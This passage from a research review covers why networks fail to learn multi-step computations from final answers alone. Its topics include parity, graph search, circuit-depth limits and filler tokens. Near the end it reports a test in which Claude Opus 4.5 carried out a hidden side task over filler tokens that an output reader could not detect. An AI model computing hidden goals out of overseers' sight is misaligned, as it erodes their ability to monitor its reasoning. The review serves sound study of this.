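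Bai and colleagues mention that a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights still levels off at 95%. This refers to the largest MathGLM, but Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch, and its accuracy doesn't appear to have levelled off. Accuracy on four-digit products was 79.7% with 10 million weights, 80.4% with 100 million, 90.0% with 500 million and 94.9% with 2 billion. On five-digit products, it rose from 59.6% with 500 million weights to 89.9% with 2 billion. Those two models both have 40 layers, so the gain came from a wider network.

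The smallest MathGLM has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-2 Small but did far better on four-digit products. It has 15 layers and trained on about 60 times as many examples, most of them other kinds of arithmetic. So one can't infer much about a model's limit from its size without also knowing what it trained on.

By 2026 several general-purpose models could answer nearly all four-digit multiplications correctly without intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues suspected that some commercial models were using a calculator, but that can't explain the high accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B, which Baherwani and colleagues ran themselves. Its success doesn't contradict the experiments on small networks, because general-purpose models learn from more than final answers. Their training text contains worked multiplications and many easier products, and they later practise written reasoning. Any of these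 could have taught them the steps that a small network fails to find, or their size alone could have been enough. None of these studies shows which explanation is right.

### Which explanation is right?

There is good evidence that a two-layer network can multiply four-digit numbers directly and that training on answers alone often fails to teach it the middle digits, but the reasons for this failure are less certain.

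Bai and colleagues describe the answer-only network as stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights would improve. They show that the loss stopped falling, but this could also happen if the network needed far more training or more varied data. They didn't try adding easier products, which would be a simple way to check. The closest test comes from Qiu and colleagues, who report that a two-layer network with reversed answers, apparently also trained with easy examples, got 33.6% of five-digit products right, compared with the 1% that Bai and colleagues got on an easier task.

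The idea that a network needs a free position before each digit is also unproven. Satariyan and colleagues trained the version without spaces only once, and they say experiments are still missing with spaces only in the question, with spaces only in the answer, and with other tokens in place of spaces. Free positions can't be necessary in every case, because a model trained on the padded and reversed format in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* reached 100% accuracy with one token per digit and no extra tokens between digits.

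Easy examples aren't a complete explanation either, because the network that got only 8% of four-digit products right with the ordinary format had the same easy problems in its training data as the one that got 100%. Easy problems seem to help only when the format makes it clear that the same method applies to the hard ones. In the ordinary format, each digit's position depends on the length of the numbers, so what a network learns about the hundreds digit in a short problem may not carry over to a long one. Padding keeps every digit in the same position, which may be why it raised accuracy from 8% to 73% without any other change.

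## Why is it hard to discover the steps from the answers alone?

The gap between what a network can compute and what it learns from training on answers appears in multiplication and also in some tasks simple enough to analyse mathematically.

For each batch of examples, training calculates the gradient, which estimates how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works well if a half-learned method already gives better answers than no method. But if a method helps only once all its parts are in place, the gradient contains almost no information about which parts are missing.

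### Six hidden positions out of twenty

The standard example is parity. The input is 20 random bits. Someone has secretly chosen 6 of the 20 positions, and the answer is whether those positions hold an odd number of ones. Suppose the hidden positions are 2, 5, 9, 11, 14 and 19, and in one example they hold 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. That makes three ones, so the answer is "odd". The learner sees only the 20 bits and the answer.

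There are 38,760 ways to choose 6 positions out of 20. Suppose a learner has found five of the hidden positions but chose position 12 instead of 19 for the sixth. Its answer is wrong whenever bits 12 and 19 differ, which happens half the time, so it does no better than guessing. Every wrong set of positions scores 50%, however close it is to the right one, so a learner that tries out sets can't tell whether it is getting closer.

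The answers contain enough information to find the hidden positions. Each example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so about 16 examples narrow 38,760 sets down to about one, and a computer could check every set in a moment. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, also works. It treats each example as an equation and combines the equations. For instance, if two inputs differ only in bit 7 and have different answers, position 7 must be one of the hidden ones. Ordinary training instead works out each example's effect on the weights separately and averages the effects.

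Suppose the training data also shows the running parity after each hidden position, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 in the example above. The first value always equals bit 2, while any other bit matches it only half the time, so the learner can find position 2 by checking at most 20 candidates. The second value depends on the first value and one more bit, which leaves 19 candidates. All six steps take at most 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 + 15 = 105 checks. Partial progress also improves the learner's predictions, because once it has found position 2 it predicts the first value correctly every time.

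### How little the gradient depends on the hidden positions

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a small network to compute the parity of randomly chosen input bits. Its hidden layer was ten times as wide as the input, which they prove is wide enough to compute any parity. The network learned more slowly as the input grew, and at about 30 bits it did no better than chance within any reasonable training time.

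To explain this, they compared the gradients that different hidden sets would produce. Let H be the collection of possible target functions, one for each hidden set. For a network with weights w, the variance of the gradient across the collection is at most

G(w)² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of functions and G(w) measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. With 6 hidden positions out of 20, |H| is 38,760, so the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden positions is typically no more than 1/197 of G. With 30 bits and any subset allowed, |H| is about a billion and the share falls to about 1/33,000. The rest of the gradient is the same whichever positions are hidden.

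The bound holds for every network design, so making the network wider or deeper doesn't help. It requires that the possible target functions are uncorrelated with each other, as parities are, that the loss is one of a few common kinds, and that the positions are chosen at random. If the positions are known in advance, researchers can choose a network that suits those positions, and training can succeed.

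The theorem concerns the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, and the conclusion that training must fail also depends on assuming that each gradient has a tiny error of the most unhelpful kind. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that this doesn't rule out learning parity by stochastic gradient descent, the usual kind of training, which uses small random batches. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) reports that later work proved stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently, but only from elaborate starting weights instead of the usual random ones.

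Ordinary training can also learn small parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes networks that learn 3 hidden positions out of 50, a choice among 19,600 sets. There are only about twice as many ways to choose 6 positions out of 20, so a network might well learn that parity too with enough training. The problem becomes hard as the input grows, because if half of the positions are hidden, each extra bit roughly doubles the number of sets.

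Wies and colleagues tested this case with a transformer the size of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. With 32 bits there are about 600 million possible sets, and the model had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps. When the model was also trained on intermediate parities, it learned the task easily. In these experiments, accuracy either stayed near chance or passed 95% soon after rising above it, as one would expect from a task that gives no partial credit.

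### What changes when training shows the steps

Wies and colleagues also analyse a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time. They prove that if it is trained on the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the whole set, the number of updates needed grows only as a power of the number of bits. Without these intermediate targets, the number grows exponentially, at least when each update uses the full average gradient.

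They extend the first half of this result to every task that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Such a task breaks down into simple logic operations, and a network that trains on the result of each operation can learn it efficiently. But if standard cryptography is secure, some of these tasks are impossible for any efficient method to learn from answers alone. Intuitively, anyone who could learn to predict a cipher's output from examples would have broken the cipher. The positive result requires someone who already knows the method to supply the intermediate results. Wies and colleagues leave open how many of those results a learner needs.

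Kim and Suzuki reduce the number of updates to one for any parity. Their model is a one-layer transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output and produces one intermediate parity at a time. To learn in one update, it must receive the correct earlier parities at every step during training (teacher forcing). But the network is heavily simplified. Its attention depends only on positions, and a fixed formula turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the model only has to learn which two bits to read at each step. It can also learn without teacher forcing, but then it needs more updates and extra data for checking its own intermediate results.

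Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar contrast with pictures. Each example was a set of small images, each showing a line sloping up or down, and the answer depended on whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. They trained one network for 20,000 steps on only the final answer, and another for 2,500 steps on both the answer and the slope of each line. The gap in performance grew quickly with the number of images, until the answer-only network made no progress.

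### Questions that give nothing away in small pieces

The parity theorems rely on a large collection of possible hidden sets, but most tasks have one fixed rule. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that works for a single task, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens a learner must look at together to get any useful information about the answer, given that it can also count how often each token occurs. For parity with 6 hidden positions, the degree is 6, because any five of the hidden bits leave the answer at 50–50. When the running parities are written in the text, the degree is 2, because each value depends on the previous one and a single bit.

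Abbe and colleagues also studied a task in which a list of links joins 2n points into either one large ring or two separate rings of n points, and the model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. They trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million weights from scratch, and the amount of training needed rose steeply with n. For n = 7 and above, the smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps. When they trained a model to write out the route from one of the points, it learned the task easily.

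Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if, and only if, the task's globality degree stays constant as the problems grow. They prove only that a high degree prevents learning on a variant of the ring task. The proof assumes random starting weights and gradients averaged over all inputs, so it doesn't cover models already trained on large amounts of text. For the same variant, they prove that giving the model space to write intermediate steps doesn't help if its training includes no examples of those steps.

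### Why shortcuts win early

Unlike parity questions, the questions in most tasks contain surface cues that help predict the answer. When Abbe and colleagues replaced the rings with random graphs of 24 points and 24 links, a transformer got more than 80% of the test questions right after about 2,000 training steps. It seems to have used the number of links at each point, since a point with many links is more likely to be connected to any other point.

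A model learns a cue like this early because each small move towards using it lowers the loss a little. On a yes-or-no question, guessing gives an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a cue that is right 80% of the time brings this down to about 0.50. A chain of dependent steps may lower the loss only when all the steps work together. The cue also weakens the training signal for the proper method, because the examples it predicts correctly then add little to the loss.

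Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task without such cues. Each problem is a star-shaped graph with several branches of equal length running out from a central point, such as 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0. The model receives the nine links in random order, the centre 7 and the target 8, and has to name the first point on the way to the target, which is 5. Working backwards takes three steps, from 8 to 1, 1 to 5 and 5 to 7. The branches all look alike, so a model that doesn't follow the links can only pick one of the centre's three neighbours at random.

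The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million weights on 100,000 of these graphs and their answers. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is itself a shortcut. Accuracy then jumped to almost 100% on graphs with three-step branches, but not on graphs with four-step branches. With four steps, the training loss kept falling because the network was memorising the training graphs, but it still guessed on new ones. Versions with 16 and 32 layers did no better, so a lack of layers was probably not the problem.

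Larger models, already trained on general text, handled somewhat longer branches. The table shows the greatest branch length at which each model beat chance for at least one number of branches. Each model trained on one branch length at a time.

| Model | Graphs in training | Longest branch |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps |
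| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | none, only examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Training failed to teach the models some tasks they were able to do. Models trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance, but some of those trained on five steps beat chance on graphs of up to eight. Whether a model learned the method in training also seems to have been partly luck. Fewer branches shouldn't make the task harder, but on five-step graphs, GPT-4o was almost perfect with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches and at chance with 4. Qwen 3-32B succeeded with 4 and 5 branches and failed with 2, 3 and 10. The larger models were also trained on few graphs, and Xu and colleagues can't rule out that more would help.

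They doubt that the limit will suddenly disappear in the strongest models. But the newest model they tested was GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have done far better than earlier models on other tests of direct answers, so the limit of seven steps may already be out of date.

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports a similar result. Ordinary next-token models stayed at about 20% accuracy on stars with five branches, which is chance. Diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order, reached high accuracy in some training runs, where they learned to write the route from the target back to the centre. In that order, each point follows from the last by a single link. Models that didn't learn this order early in training could fall back to guessing.

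### Taking the shortcut away

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) uses logic problems to test whether removing distracting cues is enough for a network to learn the proper method. Each problem lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. For example, if 0 and 2 are facts, and the rules are that 0 and 2 together give 4 and that 4 gives 3, then 3 follows in two steps.

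Randomly generated problems contain cues to the answer. In one set, how often the statement appeared in the problem correlated with whether it could be proved at 0.43, and the number of rules did so at 0.28. The researchers added near-copies of the problems with the opposite answer, which cut these correlations to 0.08 and 0.02. This made no clear difference for eight-layer models trained only to answer directly (−0.6 points, with a margin of 7.8). Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies entirely on cues has nothing left to learn from once they are gone.

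A "corrective objective" helped most. It trained the model both to answer each problem directly and to write out the derivation, with a mask that kept each part from seeing the other. This raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 points on problems of up to six steps, the longest in training. Removing the cues as well added another 7.1 points.

The researchers then increased the number of layers from 8 to 128. Direct answers caught up with written derivations on problems of up to six steps, but written derivations still did better on longer ones. Vompa and Tammet credit the corrective objective with making such deep networks trainable. Like the running-sum loss for multiplication, this objective teaches the network the steps, so the result doesn't show that a deep network would find them from answers alone.

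Surface cues are also hard to remove completely. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained four-layer models to decide which of two points can be reached from a starting point. They tried to generate graphs without such cues, but the right candidate still tended to have fewer incoming links. They then redirected one or two links, without changing the correct route, so that the right candidate had more incoming links than the wrong one. The direct-answer model's accuracy fell sharply. The model also did poorly on routes of 7 to 12 links after training on routes of 3 to 6.

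Training on written steps didn't prevent shortcuts in this experiment. The model that wrote out its route used a similar cue to choose the first point, and it did worst on the longer routes. The two models that did best on those routes were trained without written steps. They fed their internal state back in as input several times before answering, which seems to have made a step-by-step search easier to learn. So training on answers alone can produce a general method if the network's design favours it.

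### When more data, easier problems or hints help

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016), an early study of hints, trained networks to tell whether three small shapes in a picture were all the same, even if some were turned or enlarged. The hints named the shape, if any, in each of the picture's 64 squares. One design applied the same small network to every square and passed the results to a second network. The study trained this design with and without hints, and also trained a plain network without this structure. The table gives the share of wrong answers on new pictures, which would be 50% for guessing.

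| Training pictures | Structured, with hints | Structured, no hints | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% | 49.9% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% | 50.1% |

Even without hints, the structured network did better with more training pictures, while the plain network didn't improve. The structured network had fitted all three training sets perfectly, so with fewer pictures it was mostly memorising. But more data alone didn't reliably solve the problem, since a version of the structured network trained on a stream of about a million new pictures still got 27.5% wrong. Gülçehre and Bengio concluded that training was getting stuck, and suggested that people, too, need guidance from others to learn some abstract ideas.

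Two years later, Ramapuram and Webb (2018, *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*) solved the task without hints, using an ordinary network with 98.5% fewer weights than the original plain one. They trained it with newer techniques, including better starting weights and a different rule for updating them. On 80,000 pictures its error was 1%. They also found that the original plain network began to improve after more than 1,000 passes over the data. Some of the difficulty in 2016 therefore came from the training methods of the time, and the same could be true of the failures reported in 2026.

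Ramapuram and Webb then made the task harder by asking whether eight symbols of four kinds could be sorted into matching pairs. None of the standard networks they tried got above 92% after 100 million examples. A new design solved the eight-symbol version, but nothing they tried fully solved a version with 14 symbols of seven kinds.

Easier problems can help too, as they did with multiplication. Suppose some inputs in the parity task contain a single 1. The answer is then "odd" exactly when that 1 is in a hidden position, so 20 such inputs, one for each position, reveal the whole set.

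The same idea works for searches through graphs. Xu and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long searches. These models carried out searches of at least 15 steps almost perfectly without writing out any intermediate steps. Each extra step repeats the same move, so a network that can follow three links back needs to learn little more to follow four. Xu and colleagues deliberately excluded this help by training each model on a single length.

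Written steps helped most. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the route backwards from the target, it solved stars with 20-step branches after only 20 updates. But this training requires someone who already knows the method, while mixing easy and hard problems requires only smaller versions of the same task.

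## What can one pass not compute, and do extra tokens or repeated layers help?

Most of the networks in the last two sections failed because training didn't find weights that would have worked. The fixed number of layers sets a limit that no training can remove, because some problems need more steps in a row as they get longer. Theorists can prove a good deal about this limit, although the main result depends on an unproved assumption. The limit concerns problems that keep growing, so we can't use it to work out the length at which a given model must fail. Running the layers several times gives a model more steps in a row, while meaningless tokens before the answer only give it more room to work in.

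### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

Theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of gates that each take in yes-or-no values and output one. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs yes if more than half of its inputs are yes. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through from input to output.

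TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length n and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. A gate can take any number of inputs, so its output can depend on the whole question at once.

TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, polynomial size and majority gates. A transformer resembles such a circuit because it has the same number of layers for a question of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand. Majority gates can count, so they can imitate the weighted averages that attention takes over earlier tokens. A 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal, which He and colleagues build on, places everything that one pass can compute in TC⁰, provided that the numbers inside the network have no more than about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. The blog Computational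 Complexity (2025) also uses TC⁰ as a rough model of neural networks.

A shallow circuit can compute parity, which is hard for networks to learn from answers. Six bits contain an odd number of ones if the count is at least 1 but not at least 2, at least 3 but not at least 4, or at least 5 but not at least 6. One row of counting gates can check all six thresholds at the same time, and a few more rows combine the results. A longer input needs more gates but no more rows. Multiplication, division, sorting and sums of many numbers can also be computed by shallow circuits of this kind (the class TC⁰), so the trouble networks have with the middle digits of a long product doesn't come from a basic limit on fixed depth.

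### Shuffling five objects

To find a task that fixed depth can't handle, He and colleagues use sequences of shuffles. Five objects start in the order ABCDE. Shuffle p moves the objects in places 1, 2 and 3 to places 2, 3 and 1. Shuffle q moves the objects in places 3, 4 and 5 to places 4, 5 and 3. Doing p and then q gives CAEBD, while doing q and then p gives EABCD, so the order of the shuffles matters.

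Five objects have 120 possible shuffles, and 60 of them can be made with an even number of swaps. These 60 form the group A₅. Each question lists n of these shuffles, and the model has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as applying all n in order. A random guess is right one time in 60.

A written solution keeps a running result and updates it once for each shuffle. A network can take fewer steps by repeatedly combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as it can with sums. This takes three rounds for eight shuffles and seven for 128, with one more round each time the number of shuffles doubles. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to log n, including the A₅ problem.

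Turning a clock hand by a list of amounts is much easier, because the order doesn't matter and a circuit only has to count how often each amount occurs. For some groups in which order does matter, a circuit can still do the work in a fixed number of counting stages. The work doesn't break up this way for A₅, and as far as anyone knows, the circuit's depth has to grow with the length of the list.

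### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as

the highest value of Pr[C(x) is the correct answer], over all circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ,

where x is a random question of length n. The numbers d and s have to be fixed first. For questions of one particular length, a large enough circuit can simply hold a table of every question and its answer, and it would score 100%.

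A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit can solve every question as the questions get longer. It may be that only a tiny share of questions causes trouble, so a model could still score close to 100% without written steps. A task is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of long questions. It is maximally serial if a shallow circuit can do no better than guess. Groups of shuffles and turns provide an example of each:

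| Task | Best that a shallow circuit can do on long lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of a clock hand with 60 positions | 100% | not serial |
| A₅, when at most three shuffles in almost every list change anything | close to 100% | inherently serial |
| All 120 shuffles of five objects | 1 in 60, twice the rate of guessing | average-case serial |
| A₅, with random shuffles | 1 in 60, the rate of guessing | maximally serial |

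The third task has a shortcut. By counting the shuffles that take an odd number of swaps, a circuit can determine whether the answer takes an odd or an even number, which narrows the 120 candidates to 60. Random lists from A₅ don't have this shortcut.

### Why a model without its written steps falls to the ceiling

The necessity theorem concerns a model whose written steps are replaced, before it answers, with something that doesn't depend on them, such as filler tokens or a second copy of the question. He and colleagues prove that any such model's accuracy is at most the task's ceiling, however the model was trained.

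The model may have run a thousand passes to write its steps, but once those steps are replaced, nothing from those passes can reach the answer. The answer depends only on producing the replacement, which a shallow circuit can do, and on one more forward pass. If the first stage has depth 10 and the second has depth 100, together they form a circuit of depth 110. That depth is still fixed, so the ceiling applies. The same proof covers any procedure with a fixed number of passes, including an answer of a few tokens.

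The harder part is to show that the ceiling for A₅ is 1 in 60. Suppose that a shallow circuit did slightly better than this on random lists. Someone with a particular list g₁, g₂, g₃ could disguise it by picking random shuffles h₀ to h₃ and changing the list to

h₀⁻¹g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂, h₂⁻¹g₃h₃,

where h⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes h. Each disguised list is random, so the circuit has its small advantage on it. When the three shuffles are combined, h₁ and h₂ cancel, which leaves h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂g₃)h₃. Undoing h₀ and h₃ gives an estimate of the real answer.

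A circuit can do this many times in parallel, but the most common estimate may be wrong, because the circuit may make one particular mistake very often. The proof therefore compares the estimates with a stored table of the circuit's usual mistakes, and the structure of A₅ ensures that only one answer fits the table. This gives a shallow circuit that solves every list. By Barrington's 1989 theorem, any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a list of shuffles from A₅, so this circuit would put all of NC¹ in TC⁰.

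He and colleagues prove two companion results. Their depth theorem limits how well a quick procedure can imitate a model's written steps. On a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for no overlap, the imitation differs from the original by at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that always gets A₅ right, the difference is therefore at least 59/60 on long lists. Their locality theorem shows that a shallow circuit must be able to read the answer from the question and the finished steps, because the model needs only one pass to answer after writing them.

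### The unproved assumption

The ceiling for A₅ depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. Theorists generally believe they are, but He and colleagues listed the question as open in September 2026.

Since then, several long-standing questions in complexity theory have been settled, not always as researchers expected. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time and on which many other results depended. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Neither result decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the ceiling of 1 in 60 would no longer hold, but the necessity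 theorem would remain true.

One version of the theory doesn't need the assumption. If every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, however long the input, one pass can't count over a long text, and the relevant class is the smaller AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ circuits can hardly do better than guessing at the parity of a long string of random bits. He and colleagues use the log n-bit version in their main text because it is standard in this field.

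### Tests on small networks

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles from A₅. Models that wrote out the running result after each shuffle answered correctly at every length. When they replaced these steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Some models that they trained further with rewards for correct final answers got 71% to 80% with their written steps and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

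Other models never wrote any steps. To rule out a weak training signal as the cause of errors, the researchers trained these models to predict the correct running result at every position. Accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew, at 16 shuffles with two layers and at 64 with four layers. A model with eight layers got 88.6% at 64. Whatever the length of the list, models with two layers could track the result for about 8 shuffles, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. In these tests, each doubling of the layers let a model track the result almost four times as far.

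Some of the failures come from training rather than depth. In one test, the models wrote down only every second running result, or fewer, and none did better than guessing. Each step then combined only a few shuffles, and four-layer networks trained on every running result had kept track of about 30 in a single pass. So these models probably had enough layers but failed to learn the larger step, as in the experiments of the previous section. Training also failed to find the full method for one of the groups whose ceiling is 100%, so the networks without written steps got only a quarter of its long lists right, which is what counting alone can achieve.

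### Tests on open-weight models

The researchers also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights on a version of the A₅ task written in words. Each prompt gave an object's starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table of what each rotation does to each of the 60 orientations. With its full written reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. With no reasoning, or with filler in its place, no model got more than 3% right for any number of rotations tested.

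This supports the theory less than it appears to. Four rotations need only two rounds of combining, so limited depth can hardly explain why a large model struggled. The models also did just as badly on the two control groups, where a shallow circuit can solve every question. They probably struggled because the task was unfamiliar and required exact lookups in a long table.

In the last tests, which used real mathematics problems from MATH-500 and two years of AIME papers, even plenty of filler did not make up for missing reasoning steps. Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and Qwen3-32B wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers then replaced it with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME.

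Keeping part of the reasoning helped about as often as that part already contained the answer:

| Share of the reasoning kept (Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024) | Accuracy | Problems whose answer already appears in that part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the tokens was as harmful as deleting them. He et al. attribute the harm to the depth that one pass would need to restore the order. However, shuffling tokens also destroys information, so a model with any number of layers might be unable to tell which numbers belonged together.

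No one knows the highest score a model could reach on these benchmarks in one pass. Without their reasoning, the four models still got 13% to 33% of MATH-500 right, and the largest model scored highest. He and colleagues describe this remainder as the part of the benchmark that the model can solve without serial computation. The size of that part depends on the model, because a stronger model can solve more in one pass, as GPT-6 Astra does on competition problems.

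### Why short problems are different

The theorems show that for any given depth and size, there is some length beyond which a circuit's accuracy falls to the ceiling. They don't give that length, which can be very large for a large model. For a fixed length, a network can be shallower if it is larger. A table that solves every list of eight shuffles in one step would need 60⁸ entries, or about 168 trillion. If the network first combines the shuffles in two groups of four, it needs two steps and tables of about 13 million entries. If it combines them in pairs, it needs three steps and tables of only 3,600 entries.

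Models with dozens of layers should therefore have enough depth for the problems researchers usually test direct answers on. Most models fail on chains of five to seven operations, but these chains are short relative to that depth, and GPT-5.5 solves nearly all of them. A model that fails on such a chain may start computing in a late layer, use several layers for each operation or never have learned to chain operations. The theory is relevant to the claim that training will eventually make written steps unnecessary for problems of any length.

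### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens, such as a hundred dots before the answer, give the model more positions where it can compute and store results. The same layers process every position, so the dots allow more parallel computation but not a longer sequence of steps. In theory, they can replace written steps only if the work can be done in parallel.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found roughly what this theory predicts. According to Baherwani and colleagues' summary, filler improved performance on tasks that can be split into parallel parts, but only after models were specially trained with it. Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained models with a special "pause" token and found a benefit that didn't carry over to ordinary pretrained models.

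More recent models benefit from extra tokens without special training. On Greenblatt's 907 competition problems, repeating the question or adding filler raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%, about an eighth of the model's gain from writing out its reasoning.

Repeating the question might help for a reason that doesn't apply to dots. A model processes the start of a question before it has seen the end, but every token in a second copy can draw on the whole question. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test repeated questions, so their results can't confirm this.

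They tested filler on thirteen models by inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. The table shows how much accuracy changed on the multiplications and chains of operations described earlier.

| Model | Four-digit products | Chains of five to seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | +7.1 | +30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.0 | +11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.0 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.8 | +8.7 |
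| GPT-5.2* | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| GLM-5 | −3.0 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.7 | +0.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | +4.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5* | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +3.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +7.3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.1 | −2.9 |

Most of the scores behind these changes have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. An asterisk again marks a model whose reply the researchers couldn't write the start of.

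The largest gain, Opus 4.6's on the chains, is the least reliable. The model scored 91.7% with filler, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The researchers discarded replies that contained written reasoning, and the standard error implies that only about 80 of the 1,000 replies remained. Those were probably for some of the easiest problems. The model's gain on the products doesn't have this weakness, because nearly all of those replies counted.

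None of the open-weight models gained clearly on the chains, while four of the seven gained between 3 and 8 points on the products. This fits the idea that filler adds only width, because the products can be computed in parallel and the chains can't. But Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved on the chains by 9 to 11 points. Extra width may also help on chains this short, for example by letting a model work out later operations for several possible intermediate results. Baherwani and colleagues don't know what the models compute on the filler.

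### Is the gain really computation?

The content of the filler affects accuracy, although it is the same for every question and carries no information about the answer. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including lists of animals, Fibonacci numbers and random digits. On multiplication, the kinds that helped most with no solved examples in the prompt tended to hurt with ten, and vice versa. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of words lowered multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Filler can therefore change the kind of reply a model gives as well as how well it calculates.

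Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the filler tokens to work on the question. They blocked the filler tokens from attending to any earlier text, so nothing computed at those tokens could depend on the two numbers to be multiplied. Without solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B still did better at multiplication with filler than without it. In that setting, the model can't have used the filler to compute the product. The researchers suggest that the filler may instead shift the model's attention or the positions of the later tokens.

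Other tests on the same model suggest that it does compute over the filler, though they used an easier task, counting the variables in a piece of code. A probe could read the correct count from the model's state over the filler more accurately when the filler was a list of animals, which helps a lot, than when it was Fibonacci numbers, which help little. The researchers also copied the internal state for the animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying one of the first 30 or so layers recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying one from layer 70 upwards reduced accuracy. But the early layers may only set up later work and hold no results, and a probe can read information that the model doesn't use.

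The best evidence that filler can support computation about the question comes from a test that gave Opus 4.5 a hidden second task. The instructions told it to answer a multiplication with "N/A" whenever the true product was odd. It did so for 44.5% of odd products with filler and 33.5% without, and filler didn't reduce its accuracy on the other products. With harder conditions, such as a remainder of 2 after division by 3, the gain was small and could be chance. Whether a product is odd depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so this is another shallow task. The result still matters for safety, because someone who reads only the output would see the same list of numbers whether or not the model had checked the condition.

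Training didn't strengthen the effect of filler. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers and let it choose its own filler. On multiplication, it soon settled on a few kinds, such as colours and fruits, but its accuracy on a single attempt improved little, and it gained no lasting advantage over answering without filler. Training it on examples with filler didn't help either.

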